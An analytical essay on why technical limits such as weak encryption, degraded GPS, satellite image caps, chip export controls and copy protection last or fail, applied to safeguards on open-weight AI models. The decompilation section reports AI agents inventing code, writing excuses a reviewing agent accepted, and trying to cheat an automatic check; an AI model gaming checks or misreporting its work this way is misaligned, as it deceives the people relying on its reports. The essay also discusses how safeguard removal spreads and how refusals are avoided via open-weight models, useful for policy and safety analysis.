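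The date surprised people in the industry, many of whom had expected 2003 or 2004. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected their theories, one of which was that Washington wanted to talk Europe out of building its own system, Galileo. If that was the aim, it failed, because Europe built Galileo anyway. The magazine also offered a more mundane explanation, that the military's own review had found the cap no longer useful, which fits both Clinton's statement and the committee's findings.

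| Typical horizontal accuracy (95% of readings) | With Selective Availability | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian signal, figures from 1995 | 100 m | about 30 m |
| Civilian signal, measured in Kentucky in May 2000 | 45.0 m | 6.3 m |
| Signal with corrections from a commercial service, 1995 | about 1 m | little change |

The middle row comes from *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, which compares readings from one fixed station on the days before and after the switch-off. The station had better equipment than most users. People with ordinary receivers could now expect accuracy of 10 to 20 metres, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on the US government's GPS website. Surveyors and others who already used corrections gained little. The biggest gains went to users who had found corrections too much trouble, such as trucking companies tracking their vehicles.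 In 2007 the government ordered its next generation of satellites without the feature, so the cap became impossible to switch back on.

### Satellite photographs

Companies that photograph the Earth from space need a US licence to operate from the United States, and for years the licence limited how sharp their pictures could be. Until 2014 the limit on resolution, which is roughly the size of the smallest object a picture can show, was 0.50 metres. DigitalGlobe, then the main American company, had two satellites that could do slightly better, at 0.41 and 0.46 metres, and had to blur their pictures before selling them. In June 2014 the government lowered the limit to 0.25 metres, but *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery* notes that the company could not sell its newest satellite's sharpest pictures until six months after that satellite entered service.

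Foreign companies took longer to catch up in satellite imagery than in encryption. When the White House was writing a new imagery policy in 2003, the only commercial satellites with a resolution of about one metre were American. By 2021, European and Asian systems had reached one metre or better, according to a review by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), a research organisation that advises the US government on space. The Aerospace Corporation (2018) had already concluded that "shutter control", the government's power to stop companies from supplying pictures during a crisis, would not work if it applied only to American satellites.

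Satellite pictures of Israel had a stricter limit, which American law tied to what foreign companies were selling. In 2020 the Commerce Department found that customers could readily buy 0.4-metre pictures of Israel from companies outside the United States, and it then changed the American limit from 2.0 metres to 0.4, as the Office of Space Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel* explains.

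The same year, the government applied this idea to its whole licensing system. NOAA, which issues the licences, places a satellite in Tier 1 if foreign or other unlicensed sources already offer substantially the same data (*Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023*, 2023). Tier 3 is for abilities that nobody else sells. The government can put temporary conditions on these, normally for up to three years, while it prepares other ways to protect its secrets. Only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can ask for longer.

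When the first three years ran out in July 2023, the agency removed 39 conditions, including all those on one important type of radar imaging. It kept a few at the Pentagon's request. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* describes the change as a shift of responsibility to the government, which now has to protect itself against what the satellites can see instead of making the companies limit it. The system also gives officials a routine way to notice when a cap no longer protects anything.

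The war in the Persian Gulf tested how effective a limit on American satellite companies still was in 2026. From April, the companies withheld pictures of the region at Washington's request. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, describes how the *Washington Post* still identified at least 228 damaged buildings and pieces of equipment across 15 American bases. Its reporters used 128 satellite pictures published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against images from a European public programme.

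Washington worried that Iran would use American satellite pictures to target US forces. In May the Columbia Journalism Review reported that there was no evidence Iran had used pictures from any American company. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, Iran obtained images of US bases from Chinese sources before a strike that killed three American servicemen. Iran therefore had another supplier for at least one attack, though the limit may still have denied it something, since it might have used American pictures as well if they had been on sale.

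Planet Labs, one of the American companies, restored its Middle East pictures in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but was restricting them again by the end of November. The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where people use the pictures to assess damage to civilians, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026). The companies have a strong incentive to agree to the US government's requests for restrictions because it is their largest customer. In early December the House Intelligence Committee asked for a plan to regulate the whole industry more tightly. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) quotes Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the Office of Space Commerce, making the familiar objection that China can easily supply pictures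 of the same places.

American pressure does affect some foreign suppliers. Kelevitch says that by July, European export controls had delayed pictures of the Gulf of Oman after a diplomatic request from Washington. Gulf states are meanwhile looking for sources that Washington cannot block. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, and Saudi Arabia has signed a defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which operate imaging satellites. The American limit made these satellites more valuable, but it was not the reason they were built, since most were in orbit before April.

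### AI chips for China

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the chips used to train large AI models. The rules applied only to chips that reached both of two thresholds, one for calculation speed and one of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. They covered Nvidia's A100, which just reached both.

Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later did the same with the H100, cutting the data rate from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 and selling the result as the H800. The rules allowed both new chips, and Nvidia had chosen the limit that hurt its customers least.

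Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slower links can leave processors idle. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its December 2024 technical report explains how its engineers reduced the idle time. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. The engineers spread those parts over many machines but sent each piece of text to at most four of them, which limited the traffic. They also wrote software to move data while the chips were calculating, and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for this job.

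Training V3 took DeepSeek about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it valued at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The model performed about as well as leading American models of the time. Nvidia's cap on how fast the chips exchanged data still held on every chip, but it no longer mattered much. This is weaker evidence against chip controls in general than it may seem, because the H800 kept nearly all of the computing speed that matters for AI. DeepSeek's methods would also have saved time on uncapped chips.

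The US government had already closed the gap in October 2023, when it dropped the data-rate threshold and restricted chips by their computing performance and by performance relative to their size. This stopped sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's computing speed but faster memory, so it was poor for training but quite good for running a finished model. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, and in July it said it would grant licences. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if the government received a quarter of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such exports case by case. A cap that depends on government policy can end when the policy changes, even if no rival has caught up.

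Chinese buyers also obtained banned chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

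The controls still had some effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Smuggled chips cost more, arrive without the manufacturer's support and are hard to assemble into very large clusters. China's own chipmakers depend on foreign equipment that the United States and its allies also restrict. A US export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions worldwide. A company short of chips can train one impressive model by careful engineering, but it has fewer chips left for experiments and serving customers, which the model's test scores don't show.

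It is hard to say how much the controls have slowed China. Chinese developers would have had to catch up with American ones anyway, and nobody can observe how fast they would have done it with unlimited chips. The controls also gave them a reason to use computing power more efficiently and gave Huawei customers it might not otherwise have had. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Huang had an interest in looser rules, but Nvidia did lose sales, and it wrote off $4.5 billion that spring over the H20 chip alone.

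### How long rivals took, and who paid

| Limit | When buyers had an alternative | What the limit cost its own side |
|---|---|---|
| 40-bit encryption | Almost from the start; hundreds of foreign products by 1997 | Lost sales, distrust of American software, security flaws found in 2015 |
| Selective Availability | Within five years of its start in 1990 | Poorer navigation for civilians and some troops, duplicated spending on corrections |
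| Satellite image resolution | One metre some time after 2003; 0.4 metres by 2020 | Companies had to blur or hold back their best pictures |
| AI chips for China | Partly, through workarounds, smuggling and slower Chinese chips | Lost sales for Nvidia and a protected market for Huawei |

How quickly these rivals got around a limit depended mostly on what they had to build. A few programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics, and copying it cost nothing. A GPS correction station needed only a receiver, a radio and a known location, because the United States had already paid for the satellites. A company that wanted to compete with DigitalGlobe had to put its own satellites into orbit. Advanced chips are harder still, since a rival must master the manufacturing and then repeat it for every chip it sells.

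AI models fall between these cases. Training a leading model takes so many chips that few organisations can do it, but once one of them publishes the weights, copying them is as easy as copying an encryption program. How long one company's cap can protect anyone therefore depends a good deal on how far open-weight developers lag behind the leaders.

The limits caused problems before they failed. Banks turned to Brokat while the 40-bit rule was still in force, and American soldiers needed accurate civilian GPS less than a year after the government started to degrade it. An AI developer whose model refuses too much can likewise lose customers to a less cautious competitor long before anyone with bad intentions has switched. That gives the developer a commercial reason to loosen a cap while it may still be doing some good.

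## Why is one successful break enough?

Somebody who breaks the cap on their own copy of a product can often publish the result, so nobody else has to repeat the work. By contrast, a rival that wants to sell what the capped product withholds has to build something first, which takes years for satellites or advanced chips. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft researchers, explains why publishing a break defeats most protection on mass-market products. The paper is about songs, films and computer programs, but little in its argument depends on what the file contains.

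### Three assumptions about copying

The researchers used "darknet" to mean all the ways people pass on copies without permission, from swapping floppy disks to file-sharing networks. (The word now usually refers to hidden websites.) They assumed that some users of any widely distributed item will have it in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link those users.

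If a few experts can break a product's lock, or if the product leaks before the maker has locked it, customers who could never have broken the lock can download an unlocked copy. The maker therefore has to defend the product against its most capable customers, not just typical ones.

Biddle and colleagues limited the argument to things that go out to "thousands or millions of practically anonymous users". They set aside military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people hold. An open-weight AI model fits well in the first group, while a model that stays on its developer's servers is closer to an industrial secret.

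### Break-once, break-everywhere

The researchers expected people to break some individual copies of every protected product. They asked whether breaking one copy helps with breaking the next. If it does, they call the protection "break-once, break-everywhere". Their example is DVD encryption, where one program opened every disc. In a stronger design, what an attacker learns from one copy doesn't help with the others. Denuvo's game protection had some of this strength as long as crackers had to start again with each game.

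Biddle and colleagues point out that a company's exposure to piracy is proportional to the number of customers who share a key. A satellite television company may encrypt its broadcast with one key for millions of homes, while a cable company can send separate signals to small groups more cheaply than a satellite company can.

If every copy has its own lock, breaking one lock doesn't open the others, but it may still release what the lock protected. Someone who unlocks one copy of a film can send the unprotected film to people who then never face a lock. The owner of an unlocked graphics card can't send out copies of the card. Individual locks are therefore most useful on physical products and on programs tied to one machine. The researchers thought tying a program to a computer was easier than protecting a film, which also requires the maker to hide a secret key. Even so, by 2002 attackers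 had broken every copy protection system deployed for software.

A model's weights are a file, and every download of an open-weight model is identical, so a method that removes a safeguard from one copy works on all of them. Even if the developer somehow gave each person a version with a different safeguard, anyone who removed theirs could publish the unprotected copy.

Weights are also fully open to inspection. The makers of DVD players tried to hide the keys from the owners, but someone who runs a model on their own machine has all of its numbers and can watch how each calculation uses them. The developer can't withhold part of the model, because the holder needs all of it to run the model as intended.

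### How the number of holders changes the odds

Let p be the chance that one holder of a copy breaks its limit, and n the number of holders. Each holder fails with probability 1 − p. If their attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each holder has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking a limit. If 100 people hold copies, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.1%. If a million people hold copies, the chance is over 99.99%, although the limit is no weaker.

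| Each holder's chance of success | 100 holders | 10,000 holders | 1,000,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

When p is small, the chance of a break depends almost entirely on n × p, the average number of holders who would succeed. A maker whose product becomes ten times as popular has to make the limit ten times harder to break to keep the same odds. With a million holders, keeping the chance of a break below 1% would require a limit that each holder had only a 1 in 100 million chance of breaking.

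The formula assumes that everyone has the same chance and that each person succeeds or fails independently. Neither assumption is realistic. Suppose that 20 of the million holders are experts who each have a 50% chance, and that the others have no chance at all. The average is still 1 in 100,000, and a break is still almost certain, since the chance that all 20 experts fail is only about one in a million. But the 0.1% figure for 100 holders becomes unreliable, because a hundred people picked at random would almost certainly include none of the experts, while a hundred security researchers might include most of them.

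Assuming independence also ignores that everyone is attacking the same lock, so they may all fail together. Suppose a maker thinks there is a 50% chance that the lock is perfect, and that if it isn't, each holder has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding the flaw. The average chance is again 1 in 100,000, but with a million holders the probability of a break is now only about 50%. The record of copy protection gives little reason to expect a perfect lock, so makers can take little comfort from this lower figure.

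A break is more likely when people work on it together. The Linux users who broke DVD encryption shared their findings on a mailing list, so one person's partial success improved everyone else's chances.

It is also more accurate to let n stand for attempts than for people. A hundred holders who each try 10,000 different approaches make a million attempts. Nobody else is likely to notice attempts on an offline copy, whereas a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for repeated attempts and close the account.

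### Who pays for a break

Suppose a break costs $100,000 in skilled work and each user would pay $5 for the result. The break pays for itself once 20,000 users share it, and with a million users it is worth $5 million. If each user had to repeat the work, each would spend $100,000 for a result worth $5, and adding more users would not make it worthwhile.

The same calculation applies to a lock that only some copies share. If the maker changed the lock after every 10,000 copies, breaking one batch's lock would be worth at most $50,000, half the cost of breaking it. But changing the lock works only if users can't pass the unlocked product from one batch to the next, and they can do that with model weights.

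Many attackers don't need to earn their money back. The hobbyists who removed copy protection in the 1980s enjoyed the work, so valuing their time at a normal wage would greatly overstate their costs.

Safety caps differ from copy protection because a single user may value breaking a cap at far more than it costs. A government weapons programme could easily spend $100,000 on unlocking a model for itself, so having to do all the work alone would not deter it. Sharing matters more for people who couldn't afford the work or wouldn't know how to do it. They get the same unlocked model for free, and the expert who unlocked it may have had a harmless reason, as the Linux users did.

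### No recall and no repair

Makers of copy protection know that attackers will find flaws, and Biddle and colleagues observed that these makers design systems they can update in customers' homes. For example, people who watched high-definition discs on a computer had to accept updates to play new films.

An AI developer can't control how people use model weights they have downloaded, because the file works without contacting the developer again. If researchers find a way around the model's safeguards, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. Taking the model off the download page doesn't affect existing copies, and the developer may not know who has them.

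The safeguards on an open-weight model therefore have to withstand methods that nobody had invented when the model came out. If the chance of a break is 10% in any given year, the chance of at least one break over ten years is about 65%, even if attackers' tools never improve.

### When weak protection is enough

Biddle and colleagues thought the damage from one break depends on how far and how fast copies spread. If people share files only within small, isolated groups, they wrote, even break-once, break-everywhere protection is highly effective, because a break in one group doesn't reach the others. Even sophisticated protection would be useless if copies could reach everybody instantly. Most real cases lie between these extremes, and they called for studies of how fast copies spread.

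Until the mid-1990s, people mostly copied cassettes and floppy disks for their friends. A copy could take weeks to arrive, and there was no good way to search for one. The internet removed both obstacles. Copyright owners then had some success in court against central servers and Napster, a file-sharing service that depended on a central index. The researchers still doubted that lawsuits could confine sharing to isolated groups again. A student, for example, belongs to a family, a school and several circles of friends, and a few enthusiastic sharers are enough to carry popular files from one group to the next.

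Open-weight models spread under conditions much closer to the instant extreme. Public download sites host the files and make them easy to find, and people can publish altered versions alongside the originals.

The most capable models are harder to run than to obtain, unlike a copied song in 2002, which an ordinary computer could play. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of people and AI at analysing software, sorted the open-weight models it tested by the hardware they required. Small ones such as Qwen 3.5 9B needed a single graphics processor, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro needed large-scale equipment. But the researchers bought no equipment for these models, because they could use them through a commercial hosting service.

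Stolen weights may spread less than publicly released ones. A government that stole the weights of a leading model would have a good reason to keep them from its rivals, so the copy might stay with a few people for a long time. Theft is less harmful than a public release in this respect, but the thief could be the user the developer most wanted to exclude.

### How AI makes breaking cheaper

Programmers write software as readable source code, which another program converts into machine instructions. Customers usually get only the instructions. Anyone who wants to remove a lock from a program has to work out what the relevant instructions do, which is called reverse engineering. Some hobbyists go further and rebuild the source code of whole video games so they can modify the games or run them on new machines.

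On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a website where these hobbyists shared tools and tracked their progress, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes its administrator as saying that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, but now "anyone with an AI subscription" could produce a version that worked at a basic level. Some people had taken volunteers' unfinished projects and had AI complete them.

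Those volunteers partly explain the speed. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, many of the games that made headlines in 2026 built on five or six years of human work, and AI mainly did the final part, where such projects used to stall. The tools had also matured. AI agents could also check their own work automatically by converting the rebuilt code back into machine instructions and comparing the result with the original game. They could repeat this for hours without a person grading each attempt.

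Maurice Heumann, a programmer, used AI agents to rebuild a 2009 *Call of Duty* game, at first without such a check. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) recounts that four agents got through about 80% of the game in the first month. It started up and loaded maps, and the code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic and left out other parts, and the agent assigned to review their work accepted the excuses they wrote in their comments. Heumann then added an automatic comparison with the original, which the agents at first tried to cheat, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. After three months, 99% of the game's functions (the small units that make up a program) were present, and 83% matched the original exactly. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 in subscriptions, or at least $200,000 on another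 basis, so the price of a break partly depends on how AI companies charge for heavy use.

Other projects also show faster work, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from AI. The programmer Chris Lewis had been using AI to rebuild the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2*. In February 2026, Lewis (2026), in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, reported being stuck at about 75%, "perhaps for good". By August, Lewis had finished that game after 596 days and the original *Snowboard Kids* in 84. Lewis (2026), in *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days*, warns against giving AI all the credit, because the original has fewer functions, Lewis had learned a lot from the sequel, and experts had to help with nearly 5% of the matching changes. A human team had rebuilt another game, *Pilotwings 64*, in 74 days. Lewis also had the agents write down what they learned about the original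 compiler, the program that had converted the game's source code into machine code, so that later attempts would start with that knowledge, which makes such attempts far from independent.

In a controlled test, Doria and colleagues gave nine AI models two small programs that 48 people had already analysed. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood them about as well as the ten best people on each task. The models took around 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so no developer can cut off someone who uses their own copy to attack a lock.

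Neither of those programs had the heavy protection that companies put on valuable software. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 larger programs from scratch for *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* and added 44 kinds of protection, including encryption and code that detects attempts to study the program. They scored each model out of six.

| Model | Score without protection | Score with protection | Increase in cost per point |
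|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | fell by only 0.10 with protection | | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 | 3.4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.32 | between 9 and 35 times |

Protection still worked well against most models, but it barely slowed the strongest, GPT-6 Astra. Astra was also cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, averaging $13.50 per program against $42.50. At $13.50, three people who each valued a break at $5 could split the cost. Individual locks would also offer little protection, because anyone who valued a break at more than $13.50 could pay for their own. However, these programs averaged about 17,000 lines of code, and commercial software can run to millions, so breaking a real product could cost much more.

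OpenAI's safeguards limited this use of its model, GPT-6 Astra. Spence and colleagues could grade its results for only 181 of 262 program versions, largely because it often refused on security grounds. In internal tests without the safeguards or a spending limit, it fully solved 88% of the versions in one attempt and 99% within four. A person attacking a lock can avoid such refusals by using an open-weight model, if a good enough one exists.

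Weights have no source code for an AI agent to rebuild, so these results don't measure how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards. But a person trying to remove them can also quickly test whether they've succeeded, by asking the model a question it used to refuse and seeing whether it answers. Checking whether the answer is correct is harder. Someone who needs a model's help to make a dangerous virus probably can't tell whether its instructions would work.

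## When have limits lasted?

Some limits have held for decades. The United States began fitting coded locks to nuclear warheads in the early 1960s, and there is no public record of anyone setting off a warhead by defeating one. Colour copiers still stop people from copying banknotes. Microsoft's Xbox One games console resisted attackers for more than 12 years. These limits have little in common technically, and in several cases the lock was only part of the reason the limit held.

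### Locks on nuclear warheads

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a switch inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The idea came out of an inspection of American weapons in Europe around 1960. By one account, the inspectors found an aircraft carrying working American bombs, with a foreign pilot ready to take off, and the only visible safeguard was a teenage American sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

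The earliest permissive action links on nuclear weapons were three-digit combination locks, and later ones take up to 12 digits. The designers worried more about thieves wiring around the switch than guessing the code, so they buried the switch deep inside the weapon. In later models, too many wrong codes or an attempt to reach the lock disables the warhead, which must then go back to the factory. A thief may therefore get only one serious attempt per stolen warhead, whereas someone attacking an AI model's safeguards can make a fresh copy of the weights after every failure.

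Few people have tried to break these locks, because hardly anyone outside a few governments has ever had a warhead to practise on. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes them as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls", which include guards, procedures and rules about who may give an order. For years many weapons relied on those controls alone. In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller American weapons still had no such lock. Fitting the rest took another two years. Navy weapons at sea generally had no locks either, and a submarine's crew could launch its missiles only through a procedure that involved most of the people on board.

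The clean record is therefore evidence that guards and locks work well together, but it doesn't show how long a PAL would last if a million people had one at home. Even a lock that can eventually be broken is useful, because it gives soldiers time to find a stolen weapon.

### Enriched uranium

A government that wants a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, while a weapon typically uses uranium enriched to around 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the share slightly by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, so an enrichment plant has to link many centrifuges together.

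Centrifuge designs have spread much further than bombs. In the 1970s A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole plans from the European enrichment company Urenco. He used them in Pakistan's weapons programme, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The political scientist Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the stolen plans slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

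Urenco had given up on the centrifuge design when Khan took it. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and nobody came with them to explain why the engineers had chosen a particular material or dimension. Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge to pursue the stolen one and took six years to complete it, while countries that developed simple centrifuges by themselves took two years on average. Khan later said that Iran and Libya had lacked the infrastructure, trained workers and know-how to use what he sold them.

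Khan's customers also all needed the same parts, which made their orders easy to recognise. American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya, and they followed one cargo from the factory until the authorities intercepted the ship carrying it in 2003. North Korea did better, choosing a superior design and probably making the parts itself by 2009. However, its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not make that test happen sooner.

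Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, is much less confident about technical barriers. He studied centrifuge programmes in 20 countries and once-secret American and British government reports, and concluded that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or parts that export controls can stop. He also concluded that other governments would find a secret plant very hard to detect.

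The two-year average comes from Kemp's research and supports his view better than Montgomery's. Pakistan's experience shows that stolen plans can be a bad shortcut, but the other programmes show that a competent state doesn't need one. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) counts only nine nuclear-armed states, and a shortage of centrifuges cannot explain why countries such as Italy and Sweden are not among them. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that most countries with the technology had stopped short of a weapon. They generally faced no pressing security threat and valued their economic and political ties with countries that opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. Montgomery also thinks a lack of motive kept several programmes small, including those of Japan, Switzerland and Sweden.

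Kemp's argument is about states, though. A terrorist group would struggle to build, run and hide an industrial plant, even with a complete set of drawings. So as long as governments guard the material that already exists, the physical input is still a choke point for such groups, no matter how many copies of the design are in circulation.

### Banknotes and fast GPS receivers

Copiers and image-editing programs can recognise banknotes. Many notes carry a pattern of small rings that colour copiers detect, and a group of central banks supplies software companies with a separate detector whose workings it keeps secret. Adobe added this detector to its image editor Photoshop in 2003. When a user tries to open a good scan of a banknote, Photoshop shows a warning message instead of the image.

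The banknote check in some image editors is a lock inside the user's own copy of the program, like the locks on DVDs and games. It has still lasted for more than twenty years without much of a public campaign against it. Very few people have a lawful reason to print a convincing banknote, whereas Linux users attacked DVD encryption because they wanted to watch films they had paid for. Few companies make colour copiers, and they lose hardly any customers by including the check. Professional counterfeiters can avoid it, but they still have to imitate the paper, the watermark and the raised ink. The check mainly stops people who would try counterfeiting on impulse with an office machine, and it is hard to tell how many would.

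GPS receivers have a similarly obscure limit. Under Cold War export rules, manufacturers made ordinary receivers stop working above 1,000 knots (about 515 metres per second) and above an altitude of 18,000 metres, so that nobody could use them to guide a ballistic missile. Later rules changed the figures, but commercial receivers commonly still have a similar limit.

Airliners fly lower and slower than the limits, so most customers never find out about them. The main exceptions are people who launch research balloons, which rise very high but move slowly. Some manufacturers made receivers that shut down if they passed either limit, which made them useless on a balloon. Others made receivers that shut down only if they passed both, so balloonists could buy one of those and didn't need to bypass the limits.

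The satellites broadcast to everybody, so anyone who builds a receiver can leave the limit out, and some hobbyists have done so. The limit is a real obstacle only to people who can build a fast missile but not a radio receiver. There are probably few of them, though having to build the receiver may still delay a missile programme.

### The Xbox One

Games consoles usually attract determined attackers, because owners want to run their own programs on them and some want to play games without paying. Sony's PlayStation 4 and Microsoft's Xbox One both went on sale in November 2013. Attackers had broken the PlayStation 4 by 2016 at the latest, according to Kotaku (2026), but nobody publicly broke the Xbox One until 2026.

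Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that its owner might attack the hardware. Xbox security engineer Tony Chen explained the design in a 2019 talk, according to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026). From 2016, Microsoft also let owners switch an ordinary console into a developer mode that ran their own programs but not pirated games. This gave hobbyists much of what they wanted, so fewer skilled people did the hacking that pirates relied on.

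Developer mode is a plausible explanation, but the Xbox One was also a less attractive target for other reasons. The PlayStation 4 outsold it by two to one, and most Xbox One games were also available for ordinary computers, often in better versions. Nobody has separated the effect of developer mode from these factors or from the strength of the lock.

At a conference in 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated a hack of the Xbox One that he calls Bliss. It disturbs the processor's power supply at two precise moments while the console starts up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* (2026), he had to develop new tools to observe what the chip was doing. Microsoft cannot repair the flaw because it is in start-up code that cannot be changed after the chip is made. Bliss works only on the original 2013 model, not the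 later Xbox One S and Xbox One X.

Anyone using the method has to work on their own console, although somebody may eventually sell a chip that automates it. But the break also lets an attacker decrypt games and system software, and once one person has extracted those files, others can copy them freely.

Microsoft had little left to lose by then. It had released its next generation of consoles in 2020, so the lock had lasted through the years when the Xbox One made most of its money.

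### OxyContin

OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that releases its active ingredient, oxycodone, over 12 hours. People who crushed the original pill got the whole dose at once, which made it popular among people who abused drugs and very dangerous. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve.

This was a lock, and users soon shared ways online to defeat it. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) report in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that misuse of OxyContin still fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Most users probably didn't think the methods were worth the time and effort. One program could break DVD encryption for everyone, but a person who had read how to defeat a pill still had to repeat the work for each one.

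Some OxyContin users seem to have switched to heroin after the new pill was introduced. Heroin deaths in the United States more than tripled between 2010 and 2014. Many other things changed in those years, including state drug policies, so Alpert and colleagues compared states according to how common OxyContin misuse had been before the new pill. Heroin deaths followed almost the same path in high-misuse and low-misuse states until 2010, then rose faster in the high-misuse states. Each percentage-point reduction in misuse due to the new pill was associated with about 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Applied to the whole country, this estimate implies that the new pill caused as much as 80% of the increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

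*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the reformulation, and that a heroin death replaced every opioid death the new pill prevented.

Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, think these studies attributed the rise in heroin deaths to the wrong drug. They used newly released records of every pain pill sold in the country, which separated OxyContin from other companies' generic oxycodone. OxyContin accounted for only 3% of oxycodone pills between 2006 and 2012, or about a fifth of the total by strength, and the generic pills were still easy to crush. In cities where many people had misused OxyContin, extra sales of generic oxycodone made up for about 68% of the fall in OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose in places with a lot of generic oxycodone, and not especially in places with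 a lot of OxyContin. When Zhang and Guth left generic oxycodone out of their calculations, they got the same result as the earlier studies, which suggests that the effect found in those studies came from generic oxycodone rather than OxyContin.

Their objection is serious but not conclusive. No national survey asked directly about misuse of generic oxycodone, so they had to estimate it by combining sales with survey answers about Percocet, another oxycodone product. Alpert and colleagues had checked whether misuse of painkillers in general predicted the rise in heroin deaths, and found that only OxyContin misuse did. That is hard to explain if generic pills were the main cause.

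*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) studied a closer substitute, Opana ER, another strong slow-release opioid that people could still crush. Its use roughly doubled in the 18 months after OxyContin changed, an increase equal to about 41% of OxyContin's decline. In Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan it replaced OxyContin almost one for one, while in Maine and Hawaii it replaced only about 3% of the decline. In February 2012 the maker of Opana ER introduced a crush-resistant version too, and by April shipments of the old one had fallen by 99%. Another wave of people then switched to heroin in states where Opana ER had been popular.

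Graham and colleagues estimate that heroin deaths would have grown up to 33% less between 2009 and 2016 if Opana ER had not been available as a substitute when OxyContin changed. This is a good argument for applying a limit to all makers at once, although heroin dealers would have ignored such a rule and it would not have helped people who swallowed too many pills. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* describes a dispute over whether to require crush-resistant pills in Canada, where most opioid deaths had not involved crushing, snorting or injecting pills.

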